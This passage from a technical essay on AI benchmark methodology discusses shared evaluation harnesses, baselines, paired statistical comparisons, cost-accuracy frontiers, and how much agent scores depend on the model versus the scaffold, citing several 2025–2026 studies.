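Ai2's named variants, such as "3shot", serve a similar purpose. That variant also fixes the random seed that selects the worked examples, so everyone who runs it uses the same ones. If a model needs different settings, its developer can register another variant, and readers can tell from the new name that the test has changed.

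Another compromise is to share only the format of the results, as olmo-eval does when it wraps a benchmark that keeps its own code. A wrapper can take much less work than a full adapter. But the benchmark still works only with the models and agents that its original program supports, so the group doesn't get the main saving in the *m* + *n* count. A wrapper suits a benchmark that a group wants in its records but doesn't need to run with many scaffolds.

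Groups can also share only the grading, as developers do when they submit finished patches to SWE-bench's harness. This lets developers use new features early and keeps the scoring rule the same for everyone, but the agents may have had different time limits, tools or numbers of attempts.

Sometimes a benchmark's original agent is so closely tied to it that the agent can't move to another harness without major changes. Harbor can then offer two versions of the benchmark. BIX-Bench, a set of biology data-analysis questions, has one version that copies the original agent, which works in a Jupyter notebook, and another for general command-line agents. The first is useful for comparison with older results, and the second for comparison with other agents in Harbor. Maintainers have to look after both versions, and their scores shouldn't go in the same ranking.

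Finally, a group can start with its own code and move to a shared harness later. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes how the company replaced its own CompileBench framework with Harbor. Quesma reports a large reduction in code and no longer has to maintain the program that runs the tests. It isn't a fully independent source, since Shi and colleagues list it among their contributors' employers, but its account is believable because Harbor's developers now do much of the maintenance that Quesma used to do.

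The best time to switch from separate scripts to a shared harness depends on the tests still to come, because the money already spent on scripts can't be recovered. Suppose a benchmark's developers have written scripts for two agents, and an adapter for an existing harness would cost as much as three scripts. Another script is cheaper if they plan to test only one more agent, but the adapter is cheaper if they plan to test four more and the harness already supports them. They would also have to rerun the first two agents to get all six scores under the same conditions.

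## What a score gains from other systems' scores in the same harness

Evaluators pay to rerun old agents beside a new one because they expect to learn more from a score when other systems have been run on the same test under the same conditions. To see what each extra result adds, suppose a company announces that its new model scores 41% on a new test of 200 office tasks.

### A score of 41%

A reader learns from that figure only that the model completed 82 of the 200 tasks in one set-up, not whether the tasks were easy or hard, or whether 41% is a large advance or a step back. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions important open problems as an exception, because people care about the specific question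 and a single success matters regardless of other models' scores.

Suppose the company also publishes these results:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 41% | $2.00 |
| Older model | 33% | $0.25 |
| Program that does nothing | 6% | $0.00 |
| Office workers | 78% | $45.00 |

Comparing the two results shows that the new model did better than the older one on these tasks with these settings, provided the eight-point difference isn't due to luck. Both models could still be bad at office work, because the tasks they pass may need no skill.

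A trivial baseline, such as a program that does nothing, checks for this. On a four-option test, the baseline is 25%, which can be calculated without running anything. For agents, it can be surprisingly high. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned empty replies on the airline tasks of tau-bench, the customer-service test. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by doing nothing. The GPT-4o agent may still have skill, since it could complete requests that the empty agent can't and fail some of the impossible ones, but the 35% alone doesn't show this. In the imaginary test, the baseline is 6%, so passing tasks by doing nothing can't explain most of the new model's score.

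The human result shows that most of the tasks are possible and that the new model is well short of people who do this work. It is also the least likely to have been produced under the same conditions as the other results, because people don't work through a model API and may have different tools and more time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, addresses this by requiring reports to give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a score of 78% came from three experts with a week or thirty students with an hour.

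Costs let the reader decide whether the improvement is worth paying for. The new model costs $175 more per 100 tasks than the older one and completes eight more of them. Each extra success therefore costs about $22, while the office workers cost about $58 per success. The new model looks like good value, but only if someone can cheaply find the 59 tasks per 100 that it gets wrong.

### The argument for matching conditions

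The case for running all these systems in one harness has three premises:

1. A score depends on the test conditions as well as on the system.
2. When two systems run under different conditions, the gap between their scores mixes the effect of the conditions with the difference between the systems.
3. Running both systems under the same conditions removes that mixture.

A gap between two scores is therefore better evidence about the systems when both come from a common harness than when they come from different sources.

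Simple algebra shows why. Suppose each score is the sum of a system's ability on the tasks, *a*, and the effect of the conditions, *c*. If system A runs under conditions 1 and system B under conditions 2, the gap between their scores is

(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>) + (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)

If A scores 41% and B scores 38%, but A's conditions add four points more than B's, then B is the better system by one point. When both systems run under the same conditions, *c*<sub>1</sub> equals *c*<sub>2</sub> and the second bracket is zero. The main advantage of a common harness is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the size of the conditions' effect.

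The algebra holds only if the conditions shift every system's score by the same amount, and often they don't. In the 2023 MMLU comparison, LLaMA 65B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 37.4 points in the original code and by 15.5 in EleutherAI's version, although both models ran under identical conditions each time. A scaffold or a choice of settings can also suit one model better than another. Matching the conditions therefore removes only the part of their effect that all systems share.

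A common harness also doesn't remove score differences that have other causes. Epoch AI warns that models may have seen benchmark questions, or similar ones, during training. A model that has seen them has an advantage in any harness.

### How much the conditions matter

When test conditions have little effect on scores, readers can compare figures from different sources without a common harness. This is nearly the case for a current model on a simple test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the scores varied about as much as in repeated runs with fixed settings, although this doesn't rule out an effect of two or three points.

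Developers' own scores also agree with independent ones on this test. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and compared its own GPQA Diamond score with the published one:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
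| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. Mistral published no score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. This difference could be due to chance or to a slight advantage from the settings developers chose for their own models.

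The check was fairly lenient. The choice of 198 questions produces a standard error of about two or three points by itself, but the developers used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel in a comparison of the two scores. Taking one model per company also left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a ten-point gap between Anthropic's figure and Epoch AI's. Even so, gaps of less than three points on eight models are reassuring. A reader doesn't need a common harness to tell whether Grok 4 is better than Llama 4 Maverick at these questions.

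Published scores may agree more closely on GPQA Diamond than on most benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks, but readers can seldom tell which. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Agents give the clearest evidence that test conditions affect scores, because changing only the scaffold can move a model's score by more than ten points.

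The need for a common harness therefore depends on the test and the size of the gap. It is weak when models differ by twenty points on multiple-choice questions and strong when coding agents differ by three.

### Comparing two models question by question

A common harness also helps to separate real differences from luck, because it can store every model's result on every question. Suppose model A scores 75% and model B scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with one answer per question. The standard error of a single score, which measures how far it would typically move with a different set of equally good questions, is

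SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. This gives 3.1 points for A and 2.8 for B. If a reader has only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²) = 4.2 points

This formula treats the two sets of results as independent, as if each model had taken a different exam. In fact a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If B's exam happens to contain many hard questions, so does A's, and this shared bad luck doesn't affect the gap. Miller gives the formula that takes this into account:

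√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*·SE<sub>A</sub>·SE<sub>B</sub>)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. It is 1 if they always succeed and fail together and 0 if their results are independent. When *r* is 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

The same calculation is easier to picture as a count of questions:

| | Independent results | Correlation of about 0.6 |
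|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 118 | 138 |
| Only B right | 40 | 20 |
| Only A right | 30 | 10 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 30 |
| B's lead | 10 | 10 |
| Standard error of the difference | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |

B leads by ten questions in both columns. The lead depends only on the questions that exactly one model got right. B got 40 of 70 such questions right in one column and 20 of 30 in the other, and the second result is stronger evidence that B is the better model.

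By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. B's five-point lead is 1.2 standard errors with the first formula and 1.9 with the second, so it is not quite significant even with pairing. The same lead would be significant with about 534 questions under the first formula and about 215 under the second. Pairing does change the conclusion in the imaginary office test, where an eight-point lead on 200 tasks is 1.7 standard errors if the results are independent and 2.6 if they correlate at 0.6.

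The correlation of 0.6 is a realistic assumption. Wang measured the noise for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Readers who have no stored results can use this rule to estimate the paired standard error from one score and the number of questions. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about three points.

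Repeating the test reduces the error further. Part of it comes from the choice of questions, and part from the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers reduces only the second part, but Wang found that this part is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he gives these typical figures for a model that solves about half of them:

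| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Independent, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the results depend more on which questions the test happens to contain.

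These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled.

Tables with many models need another correction. Six models make 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% significance threshold would produce, on average, about three false differences in every four such tables. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of models and tries it on six open models with 1,497 shared questions. He concludes that claims about which model ranks higher need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

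Pairing requires shared questions and stored results, but not shared code. If two groups with different harnesses published their results for each question, anyone could pair them. The estimated gap between the systems would be precise, but it would still include the difference between the harnesses. A common harness removes that difference and still allows pairing, and some harnesses also make the statistics easy. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains that Inspect Evals offers both the independent and the paired calculation.

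### How rarely anyone can make a fair comparison

Most published results can't be compared this way, because developers report different tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcing 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared with only one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%.

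These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models, which may contain more results. They also included models that generate images, audio or video, which nobody would expect to share every benchmark with a text model. But a wider search for scores also found mostly gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores from developers' materials, leaderboards and other collections. Even after filtering a pool of 188 models and 316 benchmarks down to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, it had scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs.

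Results for individual questions are scarcer still. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a common format for evaluation results and a public store that anyone can contribute to. According to *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), the question-level part of the store covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks, but only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations. In 59% of model pairs, the two models share no benchmark, so a paired comparison is impossible.

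Independent confirmation is rare too. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark they examined had results from only one party. If the only score for a model comes from its developer, a reader can't check whether the developer's settings raised it.

For agents, the scaffold has to match as well, which is why Kapoor and colleagues found so few comparable results in earlier work. Some of the results they found for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, came from models with no tools. HAL filled in most of the missing combinations, although its own table has gaps because some runs were expensive.

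### Accuracy and cost in HAL

Kapoor and colleagues had scores and costs for many models on the same tasks, so they could look for the agents with the best accuracy at each price, a group they call the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent or mixture of agents does at least as well for less money.

Mixtures matter because a user can split tasks between two agents. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. If o4-mini costs $1 per task and GPT-5 costs $5, sending half the tasks to each would cost an average of $3 per task and score 28.5%. A third agent that cost $3 per task and scored 28% would fall below the frontier, even though neither of the other agents beats it on both price and accuracy.

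On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were each on it for four. The most expensive agent to run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Accuracy scores alone wouldn't have shown this, and readers couldn't have worked it out from other published results because few evaluators report their costs.

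A very cheap model can be on the frontier despite a low score, because the frontier starts from zero accuracy at zero cost. Which models are on the frontier also depends on prices. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens. All these models are more than a year old, so the method is now more useful than the list of models on the frontier.

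In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as evidence that the choice of scaffold can change costs dramatically, but the two agents also use different models with different prices, so the comparison mixes the effects of scaffold and model even though the harness and tasks were the same. To isolate the scaffold's effect, a reader has to compare agents that run the same model.

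### Reasoning effort in HAL

HAL's comparison of reasoning settings is cleaner because only the effort changes. In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 of 36 cases in which accuracy did not improve include ties.

Chance alone could also explain the count. If the extra reasoning had no effect, chance would lower the score in about half of the comparisons and produce a few ties, for a total close to 21. Most of the results come from single runs, and some of the benchmarks are small. On HAL's 50-task SWE-bench subset, a score near 50% has a standard error of seven points, so a real gain of three or four points could easily look like a loss. Pairing the results by task would help separate real effects from chance, and Kapoor and colleagues have published the logs needed to do this.

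HAL's results therefore give good reason to doubt that a higher reasoning setting reliably helps, at least with the small reasoning budgets HAL used for Claude models, but they are little evidence that more reasoning does harm. Even the weaker conclusion would be hard to reach without a common harness, because developers that report a score at high effort often don't report the same test at low effort.

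### Repeated runs and reliability

Several of HAL's authors have since used repeated runs to study reliability, which a single score doesn't measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and on each of 26 tau-bench tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Within each benchmark, all the models used the same scaffold.

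One of their measures is whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. Two agents that both score 60% can therefore differ widely in consistency. If the first passes the same six tasks out of ten in every run and fails the other four, its consistency is 1. If the second passes each task in three of its five runs, its consistency is 0.04. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but couldn't predict whether the second would succeed on a given attempt.

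With only five runs, this measure overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task on each run should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. All 15 models had five runs, so the error affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single model's score. It doesn't cancel completely in comparisons, because it is largest for the least consistent agents.

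Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across releases spanning 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than their overall measure of reliability, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and Rabanser and colleagues say other scaffolds could give different results.

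They also gave every model five rewordings of each task and, in separate runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the tool failures well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models lost much more accuracy from it than others.

This is a problem for any comparison that uses a single prompt. If a change of wording hurts one model more than another, the ranking depends partly on which wording the evaluator chose, even when every model receives the same one. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by testing every model on the same set of wordings and averaging each model's scores, though this requires more runs.

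## How much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold

If several models run in one scaffold, the gaps between their scores show how well each works in that scaffold. To find out whether the gaps would be the same in another scaffold, an evaluator has to run every model in every scaffold, which is called a crossed design. Several studies from 2026 do this, at least in part. Some conclude that the model matters far more than the scaffold, while others find that which model scores highest can depend on the scaffold.

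### Four parts of a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide each score in a crossed table into the overall average and four other parts. (The "harness" in their title is a scaffold.)

- The model effect is the model's average over all scaffolds and runs, minus the overall average.
- The scaffold effect is the scaffold's average over all models and runs, minus the overall average.
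- The interaction is the difference between a pair's average score and the score predicted by adding the model effect and the scaffold effect to the overall average. It is positive when a model and a scaffold work better together than their separate averages suggest.
- Run-to-run variation is the difference between a single run and the average of all runs of the same pair.

To compare the sizes of these parts, they square each one and add up the squares over all runs. The result is a sum of squares, or SS. If every model runs in every scaffold the same number of times, the four sums add up exactly to the total:

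SS<sub>total</sub> = SS<sub>model</sub> + SS<sub>scaffold</sub> + SS<sub>interaction</sub> + SS<sub>runs</sub>

The scaffold's share of the variation is then

(SS<sub>scaffold</sub> + SS<sub>interaction</sub>) / SS<sub>total</sub>

The interaction depends on both the model and the scaffold, so adding it to the model's share would be just as reasonable. Adding it to the scaffold's share gives a simple measure of how much scores change when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes.

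### A worked example

Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds and get these scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 76 | 68 |
| Model B | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| Average | 62 | 72 | 67 |

B leads by four points in scaffold 1, and A leads by eight in scaffold 2. An evaluator who used either scaffold alone would report a clear winner.

The model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the scaffold effects are −5 for scaffold 1 and +5 for scaffold 2. Adding the effects of A and scaffold 1 to the overall average gives a predicted score of 67 + 1 − 5 = 63. The actual score is 60, so the interaction is −3. The other three scores also differ from their predictions by three points.

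Now add model C, a much weaker model that scores 20 and 24. The sums of squares change as follows:

| | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2,704 |
| Scaffold | 100 | 96 |
| Interaction | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 140 | 2,848 |
| Scaffold's share | 136/140 = 97% | 144/2,848 = 5% |

A and B score the same as before, and their order still reverses between scaffolds. The scaffold's share falls from 97% to 5% only because C scores so far below the other two. Both percentages are correct, but the 5% figure would badly mislead someone choosing between A and B. Adding a very poor scaffold instead of a weak model would raise the scaffold's share.

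The example has one run per pair, so it can't separate luck from interaction. Suppose each score were the average of two runs, one two points above it and the other two points below. For A and B, the first three sums would double, and the eight runs would add 8 × 2² = 32 for run-to-run variation. The scaffold's share would be 272/312, or 87%. With only one run per pair, the run-to-run sum is always zero, and the other three sums include any effect of luck.

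### Five models in five scaffolds

Wang and colleagues ran five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Every pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. All the models ran on the researchers' own machines with a limit of one hour per attempt, and the scaffolds kept most of their normal settings. This table shows how the variation divides for each kind of task:

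| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The scaffold's share, including interaction, averages 24%. It is 40% for patient histories and 15% for clinical calculations.

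Some of the interaction is probably luck, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of it. The amount can be estimated from degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently. The interaction has (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 and the run-to-run part has 5 × 5 × (3 − 1) = 50, so if runs are independent, luck alone should make the interaction sum 16/50, or about a third, as large as the run-to-run sum. For data workflows, luck would account for about 12.7 of the 14.1 points of interaction, leaving almost no evidence that particular scaffolds suit particular models on these tasks. For patient histories, it would account for only about 4 of the 14.4 points.

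The shares don't include the additional uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the best and second-best scaffolds for each of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task. Only two of the gaps were too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, and in both cases Claude Code led when running GPT-OSS-120B. So a reader can be fairly confident that scaffolds make a difference in this study, but much less confident about which one is best.

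They also calculate a ratio that compares the two kinds of change. They take the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, average it over the models, and divide by the average variance of each scaffold's scores across models. In the worked example, these averages are 34 and 10 for A and B, so the ratio is 3.4. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio is above 1 only when the scaffold sum is larger than the model sum.

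For patient histories, the ratio is 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with the three in Wang and colleagues' main results table. Leaving out two models changes the answer from "the model matters more" to "the scaffold matters more", as in the worked example. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study, with a ratio of 7.8, that compared three frontier models in three configurations of one scaffold on part of SWE-bench.

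### How scaffolds changed the medical scores

Scaffolds often affected whether an agent delivered an answer more than how good its answers were. Wang and colleagues tested this on clinical calculations and patient histories, across ten combinations of model and task type. The share of attempts that produced an answer differed by as much as 54 points between scaffolds. For example, Qwen3.6 in ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of its 96 attempts at clinical calculations. On questions that all five scaffolds answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations.

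Part of this scaffold effect therefore comes from the one-hour limit. As Wang and colleagues moved the cutoff later, the largest gap in answer rates on clinical calculations fell from 49 to 29 points, although the gaps in scores hardly changed. The effect also depends on which outputs are scored. Between 14% and 17% of the answers were in the agent's final message but not in the answer file. Wang and colleagues counted these answers, and excluding them would have changed the order of the scaffolds for some models.

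To see which features matter, they built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time, and tested it with two models. On the browser tasks, they allowed less context than the models can handle, so that the scaffold often had to summarise old messages. Without summaries, Qwen3.6's score fell from 44% to 5%, because its history no longer fitted in the context allowed. Removing the planning tool had no effect on Qwen3.6's score, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 18% to about zero, so model and scaffold can interact even at the level of a single tool.

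### Ten models on office work

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks based on ordinary work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from applicants. Each task has several parts, and the scorer gives credit for each finished part unless the agent breaks a safety rule. The study ran each combination once.

For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Part of the reason is that Goose has no tool called `read`, so an agent has to open text files with the command line. In 261 logs, Qwen tried to call unavailable tools 69 times, nearly always to read a file, while other models used the command line. But these calls came up on only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other attempts in Goose,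 Qwen worked out the right decisions and then kept reconsidering the details without writing anything down.

Applying the sum-of-squares formula to the scores that Yao and colleagues published shows how much a single model can change the result:

| Models included | Scaffold's share, including interaction and luck |
|---|---|
| All ten | 49% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 29% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 69% |

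Removing Qwen lowers the scaffold's share of the variation because Qwen has the largest gaps between scaffolds. Gemma is still about nine points below the rest, which makes the model effect look large. With Gemma also removed, the remaining eight models have averages within five points of each other, and most of the variation comes from changing the scaffold.

The 69% includes random variation between runs, possibly a lot of it. If a task's score has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, the average over 274 tasks has a standard deviation of 25/√274 = 1.5 points. Random variation would then account for almost half of the variation in scores within each of the eight models. Yao and colleagues list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

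They also tested whether the interaction between model and scaffold matters in practice. They used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then checked the choice on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Matching scaffolds to these models therefore wasn't worth the trouble for someone who accepts partly finished work, though it had a small, more visible benefit when only complete work counted.

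Stronger models also varied less between scaffolds in average score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, and its seven scores had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, but its share of fully completed tasks still varied by nine points. The same runs would therefore make the scaffold look less important if a study reported only average scores than if it reported only complete successes.

### Scaffolds that reverse a ranking

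The size of the scaffold effect also depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran three models in four scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four runs per task, for 35,472 attempts. Their results on 45 tasks from SWE-bench include a clear reversal:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
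| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

Kimi leads Qwen by 27 points in OpenCode but trails it by 16 in Codex CLI. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this reversal, since it gives an average of 180 attempts a standard error below four points. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran on only four of the benchmarks because the other two include images. It trails MiniMax by 31 points in OpenCode but leads it by 6 in Codex CLI.

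The formula gives a scaffold share of 66% for the scores in this table. With the same models and scaffolds, it gives 8% on VitaBench, where agents handle service requests over several turns, and 90% on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with long contexts. On LOCA-Bench, all three models do best in Codex CLI, where MiniMax scores 87%, compared with at most 24% in any other scaffold. Only the benchmark differs between the 66%, 8% and 90% shares, so no single percentage can describe how much scaffolds matter, even for a fixed group of models and scaffolds.

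Zhang and colleagues calculate the interaction between model and scaffold for valid completion, which means that an attempt ends normally and leaves something the scorer can read, whether or not it is correct. Kimi's valid completion rate in Codex CLI is 18 points lower on SWE-bench than expected from the separate averages for Kimi and Codex CLI, and 14 points higher on LOCA-Bench. The interaction averages 0.1 points over all six benchmarks, which hides these large effects in opposite directions.

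The rate of valid completion is a poor proxy for the score. On ClawMark, a set of office workflows that last several simulated days, Kimi completed every attempt validly in Codex CLI but scored only 12%, while in OpenCode it completed 88% validly and scored 70%. In some Codex CLI and Pi CLI attempts, Kimi's reasoning included an intention to act but its reply contained no action. These attempts scored only slightly lower than the others, so this fault doesn't explain the low average.

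Other comparisons also found large gaps or changes of order:

- Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and another's by up to 15.
- Kapoor and colleagues ran models in both SeeAct and Browser-Use on Online Mind2Web, and the order of some models reversed between the two scaffolds.
- Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, compared four scaffolds that come with tau-bench. The choice moved a single model's score by up to 26.7 points and changed the ranking of the models.

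An "up to" figure gives the largest gap found, which grows as researchers try more scaffolds and is partly due to chance. It shows how much changing the scaffold can affect a score, but not the typical effect.

A scaffold can do so much of the task that the choice of model makes no difference to the score. The benchmark check that included the tau-bench comparison began with the researchers' own test, which involved downloading and cleaning trade records. Their original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, deleted duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. A script with no model scored 96.8%, and Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5%. The scorer was also at fault, because it checked the form of the records but not whether they were true.

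Fixing the test required changing both the scaffold and the scorer. When the researchers let the model make these decisions and compared its records with the correct ones, eight models scored from 0% to 97.4%. In this case, a small model effect did not show that the models were similar. Readers who see that the model accounts for only a small share of the variation should check how much work the scaffolds left to the model.

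### Harbor's five-to-one result

Shi and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that the model matters more. They compared eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in Terminus-2 and in one native scaffold. Most of the variation in scores comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so they fitted a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own baseline, then adds a fixed amount for the AI model and another for the scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst AI models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

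The ratio depends heavily on the choice of models. The eight models run from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5-nano, which has much the same role as model C in the worked example. Comparing only the strongest model from each company would probably give a much smaller model range. The nine-point scaffold range would still be large enough to reorder two models with close scores.

The study also didn't run every model in every scaffold. Codex ran only OpenAI's models, Claude Code only Anthropic's and Gemini CLI only Google's. All eight models also ran in Terminus-2, so the study can compare the models with each other and show how much each company's scaffold helps or hurts its own models, but not how GPT-5.4 would do in Claude Code. If Claude Code works well only with Claude models, the analysis counts that as general quality, because no other company's models ran in it.

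Averaging over 54 benchmarks also makes the scaffold effect look smaller when a change of scaffold raises some scores and lowers others. In *When Agents Fail*, moving Kimi from OpenCode to Codex CLI lowers its score by 38 points on SWE-bench and raises it by 26 on LOCA-Bench, for an average loss of only 6 points. That average is the right figure for someone who wants one scaffold for all kinds of work, but it leaves out nearly all of the effect for someone who only repairs software.

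The five-to-one ratio is still good evidence that a better scaffold won't turn GPT-5-nano into a frontier agent. Shi and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way, saying that scaffold design can affect performance but is no substitute for a capable model.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how well a benchmark's ranking would hold up if parts of the test changed. They analysed 29,923 attempts from HAL and a smaller set from Harbor-Index. HAL's table is missing many combinations, so the simple sums of squares don't add up to the total. They therefore estimated the size of each effect with a statistical model that allows for the gaps.

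One of their measures, the agreement between scaffolds, is roughly the expected correlation between models' results in two different scaffolds on the same tasks. A value of 1 means that the models compare the same way in both scaffolds, and 0 means that results in one don't help predict results in the other. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, where Kapoor and colleagues saw the reversal, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

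Both figures are uncertain because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so agreement probably differs between the two benchmarks. But for Online Mind2Web, the data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement to moderate agreement.

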